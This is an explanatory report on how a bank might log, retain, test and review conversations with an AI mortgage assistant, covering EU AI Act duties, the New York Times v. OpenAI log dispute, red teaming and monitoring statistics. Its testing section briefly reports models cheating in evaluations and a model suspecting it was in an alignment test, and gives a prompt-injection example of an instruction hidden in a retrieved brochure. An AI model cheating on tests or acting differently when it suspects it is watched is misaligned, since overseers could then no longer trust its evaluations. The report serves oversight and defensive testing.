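| Both hold the request, but the text differs | Someone changed a record, or a filter edited the answer after it passed the gateway |

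Because a filter edit can be harmless, the bank has to write down in advance which differences are normal. Otherwise the reviewer will either investigate thousands of false alarms or accept any excuse.

If the records match, that confirms only the traffic that both could capture. In the 84 runs with fixed rules, Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the one through their relay, and no other connection succeeded. The bank would need similar restrictions on the assistant's servers. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest using special hardware that could prove to outsiders that the gateway is running the published software, but they have not built this.

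Even then, a bank that controls both records could make the same change to both, so a checkpoint or the provider's copy still matters. Some events never reach either record. If a loan officer photographs a customer's payslip and asks a chatbot on a private phone what the customer can afford, the assistant's log and the gateway's record will match, but neither will contain the question.

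## How long logs are kept and who may read them

An investigator can check the gateway's copy and the assistant's log against each other only while both exist. The September 3 entry also contains a customer's income and savings, and the income of a partner who never used the assistant. Keeping it for years helps anyone investigating a complaint, but also leaves more for intruders, curious employees and opposing lawyers to read.

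### Minimum retention periods

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short where mistakes take longer to show. Under the amended text from Osborne Clarke, other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period, and financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law requires. For those institutions, this probably means keeping the logs as long as the rest of the file.

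Financial law often sets longer periods. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep business communications for three years, and Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. EU law against money laundering generally requires banks to keep customer checks and transaction records for five years after the relationship ends. Each period applies to a type of document, so a bank has to decide which type a chat resembles. A question about opening hours doesn't become part of a loan file, but an affordability estimate does if a loan officer copies it there.

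When harm is irreversible, the draft European logging standard (read in the sample from iTeh Standards) bases how long logs are kept on how long the harm takes to show. An unsuitable mortgage could come to light within a few weeks if underwriters catch it, but only after many years if the customer gets the loan and doesn't fall behind until the fixed rate ends. The provider has to estimate this delay before anyone is harmed.

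### A complaint two years later

Suppose the customer in the mortgage case had not complained in 2026 but had written to the bank on September 3, 2028, to demand compensation for a reservation fee on the flat. The customer had paid the fee because the assistant said a €180,000 mortgage would suit them.

If the bank had deleted its logs after six months, the entry would have disappeared in March 2027, 18 months before the letter arrived. The bank would have been unable to confirm or dispute the customer's screenshot. The claim could still be within the limitation period, which often runs for years. In Germany, the ordinary period is three years from the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the claim.

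The bank could instead set different periods for different records. The ones below are invented.

| Record | Customer data in it | Kept for | Still there in September 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response times and token counts | Little | 30 days | No |
| Conversations with general questions | Some | 6 months | No |
| Conversations with a recommendation or affordability estimate, including tool inputs | A great deal | 6 years | Yes |
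| System prompts, eligibility rules, model versions and approvals | None | 10 years after replacement | Yes |

With these records, the compliance team could still find the €4,200 figure that the assistant sent to the calculator, read version 31 of the eligibility rules and see who approved version 14 of the system prompt. Keeping the records in the last row does not reduce customers' privacy, and old conversations are hard to interpret without them. Once the complaint arrives, the bank should place a legal hold on the entry, which suspends its deletion until the dispute ends.

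The schedule works only if the software sorts conversations correctly. A chat can start with a question about opening hours and end with a recommendation, so the bank might apply the six-year period whenever the assistant calls the affordability calculator. That rule would miss any recommendation the assistant made without calling the calculator.

### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what the bank may keep, and the AI Act leaves those limits in place. Under purpose limitation, the bank can't collect conversations to handle complaints and then freely use them for marketing. Data minimisation restricts it to the data it needs, which probably includes the calculator's inputs but may not include a customer's remark about a divorce. Storage limitation requires the bank to delete or anonymise the data once the purpose no longer justifies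 keeping it.

Customers can also ask the bank to delete their data. The bank may refuse if a law requires it to keep a record or if it needs the data for a legal claim. If the customer had made such a request in October 2026, the bank could probably have kept the recommendation and the figures behind it, but it would have needed a separate reason to keep small talk from the same session. The GDPR also lets a customer who needs data for a claim demand that the bank keep it beyond its normal deletion date.

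Regulators mostly reconcile logging with these rules by asking for a stated purpose and a retention period that fits it. In 2021 the French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended keeping logs of user activity for six months to a year, or longer if an organisation can justify it. For a high-risk system, the AI Act's six-month requirement gives the bank a legal reason to keep the log that long. Beyond six months, the bank has to rely on another law or on its own documented reasons, such as the limitation period for claims, and the mere possibility of needing the log later is unlikely to be enough.

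### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar cases. One question in these cases is how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles for users, and the conversation logs are the obvious evidence.

In January 2025 the publishers asked for an order to preserve all the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep them. Wang then ordered the company to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete from that day on, even if a user had requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). Law360 reported on June 26 that a district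 judge had refused to overturn the order.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended that autumn. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court had approved a negotiated change by October, but OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside. Some users' deleted chats therefore remained in storage.

The parties next disputed which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million and provisionally accepted OpenAI's proposal of a 20 million sample. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*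 reports. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to de-identify and produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs. These dated from before OpenAI had a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, and that it replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says the publishers were looking for a way to avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite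 history’* (2026).

OpenAI now uses the sample in its defence. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes the filings of September 4, in which OpenAI's expert reports 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates, but the publishers object that the sample is missing deleted conversations. If these had been lost at random, replacing them would hardly change the rate. However, users choose which chats to delete, and people who got a paywalled article out of ChatGPT might be more likely to delete the chat. The publishers also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages.

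The sanctions motion was still pending in September. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported on November 2 that the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on whether the copying was lawful. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), any trial was expected in 2027.

The dispute is a reason for the bank to build a legal hold feature before it needs one. If its software can't suspend deletion for one customer, a court order about that customer could force the bank to keep every customer's conversations.

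### Redaction and separate stores

Redaction replaces details such as names and account numbers with blanks or labels, but it can easily remove too little. Even without names, a colleague or relative might recognise a couple from the sentence "I'm buying a €210,000 flat on my own" next to two exact incomes.

Redaction can also remove too much. OpenAI used an AI tool to redact the 20 million conversations, and the version it produced in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, around a thousand per conversation. According to the News Plaintiffs, Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January, but the publishers complain that it still hid some of their names and web domains, which they needed to search for. Similarly, if the bank's tool hid every sum of money, nobody could discover that the assistant had added two incomes together.

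If the bank redacts an entry after adding it to a hash chain, the stored hash no longer matches the entry. To avoid this, the bank can hash each field separately and put those hashes in the chain. It can then remove one field, and the others can still be checked.

Another method is to keep metadata (times, versions, filter verdicts) in one store and the text in another, linked only by the request identifier. Engineers can then investigate a slow service without seeing anyone's salary. But metadata can also reveal private information, such as that customer 553 received a passage from a document on missed payments. The metadata for September 3 also would not explain the error, because the €4,200 figure is in the text store. Someone therefore needs permission to join the two stores, and anyone with that permission can undo the separation.

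### Hashing and deleting keys

Storing only a hash of each sensitive value gives little protection when the values are short or predictable. Nobody can calculate the original value from its hash, but an attacker can hash every possible value and see which result matches. If a bank logs monthly incomes in whole euros up to €20,000, there are only about 20,000 possibilities, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in well under a second. Three-digit customer numbers are even easier to recover, since there are at most 1,000 of them.

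The usual defence is to add a long random value, called a salt, before hashing:

$$h = H(s, x)$$

Here $x$ is the income and $s$ is the salt. If the salt has 128 random bits, there are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible salts, far too many to try. This works only if the bank keeps the salt secret and stores it separately from the log. EU law treats the hash as personal data as long as the bank can still link it to a customer.

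To delete text without breaking a hash chain, the bank can encrypt each conversation before it enters the log:

$$c_i = E_{k_i}(m_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The bank encrypts each message $m_i$ under its own key $k_i$, and the hash chain includes only the ciphertext $c_i$. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the key and leaves the log unchanged. Nobody can then read the message, but every hash still matches and a supervisor's old checkpoint remains valid.

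Deleting a key doesn't make a conversation unreadable if a copy of the key or the original text survives elsewhere, such as in a backup or a monitoring tool. An unsalted hash of the original text would again let someone test guesses about what it said. If one key covers all of a customer's conversations, the bank can't delete that key to erase the other chats and still keep the disputed mortgage conversation.

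Deleting a key also destroys evidence. An employee who wanted to hide the September 3 mistake could delete the key to its record, and the chain would still pass verification. The bank should therefore require a second person to approve early deletions and log every deletion with the reason and the rule that allowed it.

### Aggregate analysis

Some questions can be answered without anyone reading a conversation. The bank could have software count the cases where the income sent to the calculator exceeded the income the customer stated, and show staff only the total. Anthropic's Clio system uses a language model to summarise and group conversations, and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size.

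Totals can still expose individuals. Suppose one query counts 12 customers in a village who failed the affordability check, and another, which leaves out the only dentist, counts 11. The analyst can then work out that the dentist failed. Minimum group sizes don't prevent this if both totals meet the minimum, so the bank also has to restrict which queries people can combine, or add a little random noise to the results. Totals also can't settle an individual complaint, so someone has to read the log entry itself.

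### Who may read a log

Authorities have the clearest right to read the logs. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must give a competent authority access to the automatic logs the provider controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority must keep what it learns confidential. Financial supervisors and data protection authorities have their own powers to demand records, which already apply to the mortgage assistant whatever its risk class.

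An independent auditor usually depends on a contract for access to both the logs and the model. The contract can limit the auditor to a sample, a secure room or software that allows searching but not copying. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes similar restrictions, which it says are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data. Such limits protect users, but the auditor should choose the sample, because the audited company could leave out embarrassing conversations.

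Customers can use the GDPR to request a copy of their personal data, which the bank must normally provide within a month. In the mortgage case, the copy would include the question, the answer and probably the €4,200 the assistant used. The bank may have to withhold other people's data, though there would be little reason to withhold the partner's income from the customer who typed it in. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but not to a copy of the log.

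The bank should also log who opens a conversation, when and why. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that customers can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but generally not which employees did so. The access log deters snooping only if someone reads it, and the people it covers should not control it, since an administrator who can read every conversation could otherwise delete the record of having done so.

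### Suppliers that keep no data

Some contracts require the model's provider to discard questions and answers once it has processed them, often with exceptions for suspected misuse or legal duties. The provider then has no copy that an intruder could steal or a court could demand. OpenAI told customers in June 2025 that the preservation order did not affect businesses with such contracts, because it had never stored their data.

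The AI Act's retention duties cover only logs under an organisation's control, so a provider that stores no logs has none to keep or show an authority. A bank using its model would then hold the only record, and a reviewer could not check it against a provider's copy. That loss is considerable for a check made the same week but may be small for a complaint made two years later, since many providers delete routine logs within weeks anyway. The bank could ask the provider to sign a salted hash of each answer before discarding the text. If the bank kept the signature and salt with its own copy of the answer, a reviewer could later confirm that the copy matched what the model had sent, without the provider having to store any conversations.

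## Testing before release and during use

A stored conversation shows what the mortgage assistant told one customer. To find out how often it gives such advice, the bank has to test it before release and while customers are using it.

| Test | What goes in | What the bank measures | What it then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task test | Typical and difficult customer questions with known correct outcomes | Share of wrong recommendations, wrong calculator inputs and missed referrals | Whether to release, repair or limit the assistant |
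| Adversarial test | Attempts to trick or misuse the assistant | Which attacks succeed, and after how many attempts | What to repair, and which tools to withhold until then |
| Repeat test | The same fixed questions after any change of model, prompt or documents | Which conversations have a different result | Whether to accept the change or restore the old version |
| Live check | A random sample of real conversations | Estimated failure rate among actual customers | Whether to continue, investigate or restrict the assistant |

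### Task tests on the whole system

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with agreed scoring. The bank can look up these scores for the model it rents, but they are weak evidence of how well the assistant works. The September 3 mistake, for example, arose when the model used the bank's own calculator, which no public benchmark includes.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, therefore recommends testing a system the way its users reach it, with its filters, tools and memory of earlier conversations in place. The tools should respond as they normally do but have no effect outside the test. For example, the bank's booking tool should confirm appointments as usual without adding them to the loan officers' diaries.

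The guide suggests choosing the questions by listing all the topics and variations, then picking cases from each. The bank's list might combine types of income (salary, self-employment, pension) with types of household. Experienced mortgage staff would then write down the correct outcome for each case.

Scoring only the final answer can hide which step went wrong. AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes a Singapore pilot that tested a system at Changi General Hospital, which summarised patients' medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The testing firm Softserve first compared the final output with an expert's version, then added two checks. One compared the facts the model had extracted with the correct facts. The other ran those extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation followed. Simple scripts could do both checks. A similar script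 at the bank could compare the income sent to the calculator with the customer's own income, and would have caught the €4,200 immediately.

The bank should also set a pass mark before it sees any test results. Singapore AISI recommends identifying failures that are unacceptable however rare, and having staff fix and retest the system until none remain. For other failures, the bank can compare the system with its previous version or with human staff. It might not tolerate a single recommendation of an unaffordable loan, but accept vague answers about branch services as long as they are no more common than in its call centre.

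### Adversarial tests

In an adversarial test, often called red teaming, people or software try to make a system fail. The bank's testers might hide an instruction in a product brochure that the assistant retrieves, ask for another customer's details, or spend ten messages persuading it to count a bonus the customer may never receive. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers should go beyond automated single-message attacks, because some failures appear only in sustained, realistic use. It treats red teaming as one part of a wider testing programme that should also consider longer-term effects, such as changes in users' behaviour.

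Testers can attack a system more effectively if they know its internal workings. In the Singapore pilot, the firm Advai used its knowledge of how each step in Checkmate, a service that checks suspected scams, fed into the next to refine its attacks.

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. The success rate is harder to interpret because testers choose attacks they expect to work. If 5 of 1,000 attacks on a bank's AI system succeed, the bank can't conclude that 0.5% of its customers will receive a bad answer.

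Repairs can also make the assistant refuse reasonable questions. The pilot's testers therefore measured false refusals by Changi Airport's public chatbot, meaning the share of refused requests that it should have answered. For the same reason, the bank would want to rerun its ordinary task tests after every security repair.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the assistant passed all 300 of its task tests before version 14 of the system prompt went live. If it fails with probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

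$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The test is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, two million customer conversations with the assistant in a year would include about 20,000 failures. The real number could be much lower, but the test is too small to establish that.

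| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this would allow in two million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 |

Even specialists can underestimate how many prompts a test needs. In a guest article in AI Verify Foundation's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. The chance of catching it with that many prompts is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%, and 99.99% confidence would take around 92,000 prompts. The correction strengthens the article's main argument that testers can't rely on sheer numbers and have to look for unusual cases deliberately.

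The calculation also assumes that the trials are an independent random sample of the conversations customers will have. Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers but covers only 30 situations. Repeating a question still helps find intermittent mistakes. If the assistant adds the partner's income in 3% of its answers to the September 3 question, a single run has a 97% chance of missing it. The bank would need 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

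### Repeat tests after a change

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, documents and tools. Engineers therefore keep a regression set, a collection of test cases that they run again after every change. They should add cases as people discover new failures. After the complaint, the bank might add 100 conversations about two-income households to its original 300.

Suppose version 14 of the system prompt fails 6 of these 400 conversations and the proposed version 15 fails 15. Because both versions faced the same questions, the bank can compare their results conversation by conversation. Twelve conversations that passed under version 14 now fail, and 3 that failed now pass. If the two versions were equally reliable, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen only about 3.5% of the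 time. The bank has good reason to hold back version 15 and read the 12 new failures.

It should do this even if the totals are equal. If 12 conversations got worse and 12 got better, the failure rate would stay the same, but a group of customers who used to get good advice might now get bad advice.

Changes to documents, such as the untested weekly rebuilds that Paul and Nandy found at one company, need the same testing as changes to software. The bank should also run the test set on a schedule to catch unannounced changes by the model's provider.

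### Why good results may not carry over to use

The original 300 test customers included no one who was buying alone and mentioned a partner's income. The assistant could pass every test and still regularly make the September 3 mistake, because the 1% bound does not apply to kinds of conversation missing from the test.

The way customers use the assistant also changes. If interest rates rise, more of them may ask about missed payments, and people who have used the assistant for a year may ask shorter questions and check its answers less. NIST uses the term "contextual robustness" for a system's ability to keep performing well across varied real-world circumstances. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which can't reproduce this variety.

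The model may also recognise that it is in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it, but a tester who sees only good behaviour can't easily tell whether it would continue in normal use. The bank could make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations, with identifying details replaced, and by using the same tools and message formats as the live assistant.

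### Sampled checks of live conversations

Live checks avoid some of these problems because the customers are real. If the bank draws 1,000 conversations at random and reviewers find 30 failures, the estimated failure rate is 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The margin depends almost entirely on the sample size, so it would be nearly the same whether the bank had 200,000 conversations in total or two million.

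A random sample reveals little about small groups. If 2% of customers are self-employed, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them. Even if the assistant advised all 20 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for this group would be 14%. The bank can review extra conversations with self-employed customers, but then has to weight the results by group size. Suppose it checks equal numbers of self-employed and other customers and finds failure rates of 10% and 3%. A simple average gives 6.5%, while the rate for all customers is $0.02 \times 10\% + 0.98 \times 3\% = 3.14\%$.

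Reviewers will also want to read suspicious conversations, such as those with complaints or those where the income entered in the calculator doesn't match the customer's. Reading these helps reviewers find failures but gives a poor estimate of how often failures occur, so the bank shouldn't add them to the random sample. It should draw the random sample from the gateway's record, because the assistant's own log may be missing some conversations.

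The failure rate among real conversations is one of several things worth monitoring. Rao and colleagues sorted monitoring into six categories, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025. The right-hand column applies them to the bank.

| Category | What the organisation wants to know | Possible measure for the mortgage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Failure rate in a weekly random sample |
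| Operation | Whether the service is consistent | Response times and failed requests |
| Human factors | Whether people understand the system and find it good | Share of customers who know that a loan officer decides |
| Security | Whether it withstands attacks and misuse | Attempts to obtain other customers' data, and how many succeed |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and internal rules | Share of first conversations with the AI notice |
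| Large-scale impacts | Whether it benefits people | Later payment problems among customers who followed its advice |

The NIST report mostly describes unsolved problems. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, and the open questions include how often to monitor and how much of the work people should check. The bank therefore has no accepted standard for its weekly sample and has to justify the size and frequency itself. It could reasonably base both on how many customers could receive bad advice before the next check. The assistant holds two million conversations a year, or about 38,000 between weekly checks.

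The bank should also decide beforehand how it will respond to each result. For example, it might start an investigation within a day if the estimated failure rate exceeds 2%. If the system makes even one recommendation that a customer can't afford, the bank might switch off recommendations until staff find the cause.

### Correcting the errors of an automated judge

Reviewers can't read thousands of conversations every week, so many organisations use a second language model to score the answers, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge also makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it does not flag. Organisations can estimate both by having experts score some of the same conversations.

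Suppose the judge flags 6% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. If $q$ is the share it flags, the corrected failure rate is:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.06 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.77} \approx 3.9\%$$

In 10,000 conversations, a 3.9% failure rate means about 390 real failures. The judge flags 80% of these, or 312, and wrongly flags 3% of the 9,610 acceptable answers, or 288. Nearly half of its 600 flags are therefore false alarms, and it misses 78 real failures.

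The corrected rate is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If experts rated 200 answers acceptable and the judge wrongly flagged 6 of them, its specificity would be 97% in that sample, but the true value could plausibly be between about 93.5% and 99%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 6%. To narrow this range, the bank would have to pay experts to score more conversations. It would also have to repeat the comparison when the judge, the assistant or the mix of customers changes.

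UK AISI had a similar problem when it counted models' attempts to cheat in its evaluations. It used an automated monitor, which it adjusted several times to reduce false alarms. It estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by comparing the monitor's results with cases that people had identified. Because the monitor could still miss cases, UK AISI presented its counts as lower bounds.

The judge's instructions also need careful wording. AI Verify Foundation notes that "faithfulness" can mean either that the source documents support an answer or only that they don't contradict it. If the assistant promised a decision within three days and the bank's documents didn't mention timing, the answer would fail under the first meaning and pass under the second. PwC warns in the same report that a judge built on the same family of models as the tested system could share that system's biases, although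 PwC had not observed this in its own assessments. Where a simple rule can answer the question, such as by comparing two incomes, it is cheaper to run and easier to check than a judge.

### NIST's draft evaluation framework

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) offers a general method for deciding which tests and measures a particular system needs. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation tests its system through a set of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which are units related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

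Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. The bank might go through them as follows:

1. Articulate and organise. The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. The bank wants to know whether the assistant can safely advise people in two-income households.
2. Define and construct. It decides what to measure and how. The bank could choose correct use of income and timely referral to staff as its Blocks. Its Events might be the 400 test conversations, a week of attacks and a supervised trial with customers, with the income script and the automated judge as its Tools.
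3. Apply and measure. It runs the tests and collects the data. The bank keeps the model, prompt and documents unchanged throughout, so that all the results concern the same system.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. It interprets the results together and asks what they support. If the test conversations went well but a third of the trial customers mistook an estimate for a loan offer, the bank should not average the two results into a pass.

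The draft does not list tests that every system must pass. According to Marks, it recommends several complementary methods, including testing in the real world, and warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one when people make it a target. If the bank's engineers keep adjusting the system prompt until the system passes the same 400 conversations, the pass rate will rise faster than the quality of the advice. The bank can guard against this by hiding some test questions from the engineers and replacing them regularly.

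Marks considers this flexibility a strength of the framework, since organisations can get very good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. But an organisation with an easy objective can follow all four stages and learn very little, and two banks' results may be impossible to compare. NIST accepted comments until October 6, 2026, so the final text may differ. Its separate proposal for a standard on AI testing was still a draft outline in August.

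### What Singapore's testing pilots found

The Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 provides some of the best available evidence on how organisations test real applications. AI Verify Foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital summariser, a tool that drafts emails to a bank's wealthy clients and an airport chatbot. Twelve of the applications served staff and five served outside users. All but one were already in at least limited use.

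Testers ran simulations on ten of the applications, generating unusual but plausible cases. They used test data made for the particular application on nine, adversarial tests on seven and standard benchmarks on five, although the report's summary calls application-specific data the most common choice. Benchmarks were useful for general risks such as toxic content, but not for checking whether answers matched an organisation's own documents. Automated judges and human experts each scored 13 or 14 applications, depending on whether one follows the report's text or its table.

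Most testers used a few hundred cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. With a few hundred cases, even a test with no failures would usually have left an upper bound of around 1% on the failure rate. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a bank could easily devote that much time to testing.

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 applications. Five projects had trouble with access to the application or its speed, and another five with confidentiality or security restrictions. In four, the testers could not see enough of the intermediate steps, and in three they struggled to get repeatable results. Better logging would help testers see the intermediate steps, and it could supply realistic test data once an application has been running for a while.

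The pilot shows that outside firms could test working systems in a short time, and it identifies the obstacles they met. It does not show how often the applications failed or whether testing improved them, because the organisers chose not to ask for the results.

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The Foundation allows up to three months for each test, and taking part does not bring regulatory approval. Participants publish a case study, but their test results stay private unless a regulator asks for them and the participants agree. By December 2026 the programme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors.

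AI Verify Foundation (2026) lists 13 newer projects. In one, testers questioned a company chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Latin letters, since staff might use any of these. Testing only in formal Thai could have missed failures that employees encountered every day. The Foundation also describes an accreditation programme, announced in May 2026, that will recognise competent testing firms.

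The pilot also informed IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines that more than 60 companies commented on. *AI Agents*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), covers a separate trial of about four months in which the government and Google tried three uses of agents that operate computers.

### What a test record must hold

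Outsiders need more than a pass rate to repeat or judge a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces another draft, AI 800-2, which is meant to make such evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. The table shows an invented record of the bank's test of version 14 of its system prompt.

| Item | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and pass mark | No unaffordable recommendation in 300 conversations; set on August 20, 2026 |
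| Exact system version | Model "large-2026-06", system prompt 14, eligibility rules 31, product catalogue of August 24, calculator 6, input filter 5, output filter 3; default temperature |
| Test data | The 300 conversations, how staff chose them and which customers they left out |
| Prompts | Full text of every message, and the instructions to any automated judge |
| Scoring rule | Failure if the monthly payment exceeds 35% of the customer's own income; script version 2 |
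| Number of runs | One per conversation; no earlier attempts |
| Results | Every answer and tool call; 0 failures |
| Who ran it | Two named employees from the bank's testing team, August 25, 2026 |

The record should include every attempt, because reporting only the best one can make an assistant look more reliable than it is. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 conversations without a failure. If the team tries ten times with new conversations each time, the chance of at least one attempt without a failure rises to about 40%. The record should also list any conversations the team excluded and the reasons.

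Some of this material is sensitive. Engineers who see the test questions can tune the assistant to them, and several testing firms in the Singapore pilot did not want to make their methods public. The bank can leave the questions out of its public reports but show them to an auditor in confidence.

By the time someone examines the test, the provider may have retired the model, which would make it impossible to repeat the test exactly. An outsider can still apply the scoring rule to the stored answers again or try a stricter one. The outsider could also read the 300 conversations and see that no customer buying alone had mentioned a partner's income.

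## What human reviewers check, record and escalate

The bank also relies on people who read the assistant's answers and stop or correct the bad ones. Experiments show that reviewers miss many errors in fluent text, so the bank needs evidence of how well its reviewers catch errors as well as how well the assistant performs.

### When people review an output

| Kind of review | At the bank | What it can catch | What gets past it |
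|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | A loan officer releases each mortgage recommendation | Errors before the customer acts on them | Whatever the officer overlooks or can't see |
| Check afterwards | Staff read the day's recommendations the next morning | Errors the bank can still correct, and patterns across customers | Harm that happens before the check |
| Flagged cases only | Staff read the answers that a filter has flagged | The problems that the filter can detect | Errors that raise no flag |

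A review of flagged cases would have missed the September 3 answer, because the output filter used the same wrong income as the calculator.

Paul and Nandy choose the kind of review according to whether an action can be reversed and how risky it is. Their software holds irreversible actions until someone approves them. Reversible actions of moderate risk go ahead but are queued for review within a time limit, and people check only a sample of the rest. Staff can cancel a wrongly booked appointment, so a check afterwards is enough. But a customer who pays a reservation fee because of a bad recommendation may not get it back. That is a reason to hold recommendations for approval, even though customers then have to wait.

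The bank should also specify what reviewers must check. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. In September the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed that a person verify the cited authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. A similar rule at the bank could require reviewers to check the income used, the monthly payment and the eligibility rule behind each recommendation.

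### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The AI Act's oversight duties cover high-risk systems, so for credit scoring they start on December 2, 2027. Under Article 14, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
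- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

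A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. The provision that allows this mentions only monitoring, so the bank may still have to report a risk or suspend the system. It must also describe its human oversight in a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a credit-scoring system.

Neither article requires a lender to record what a reviewer saw or decided, or sets out a way to test whether knowing about automation bias makes people less prone to it. Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm each match.

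### How often reviewers miss errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and asked them to edit the drafts before sending them. Four drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

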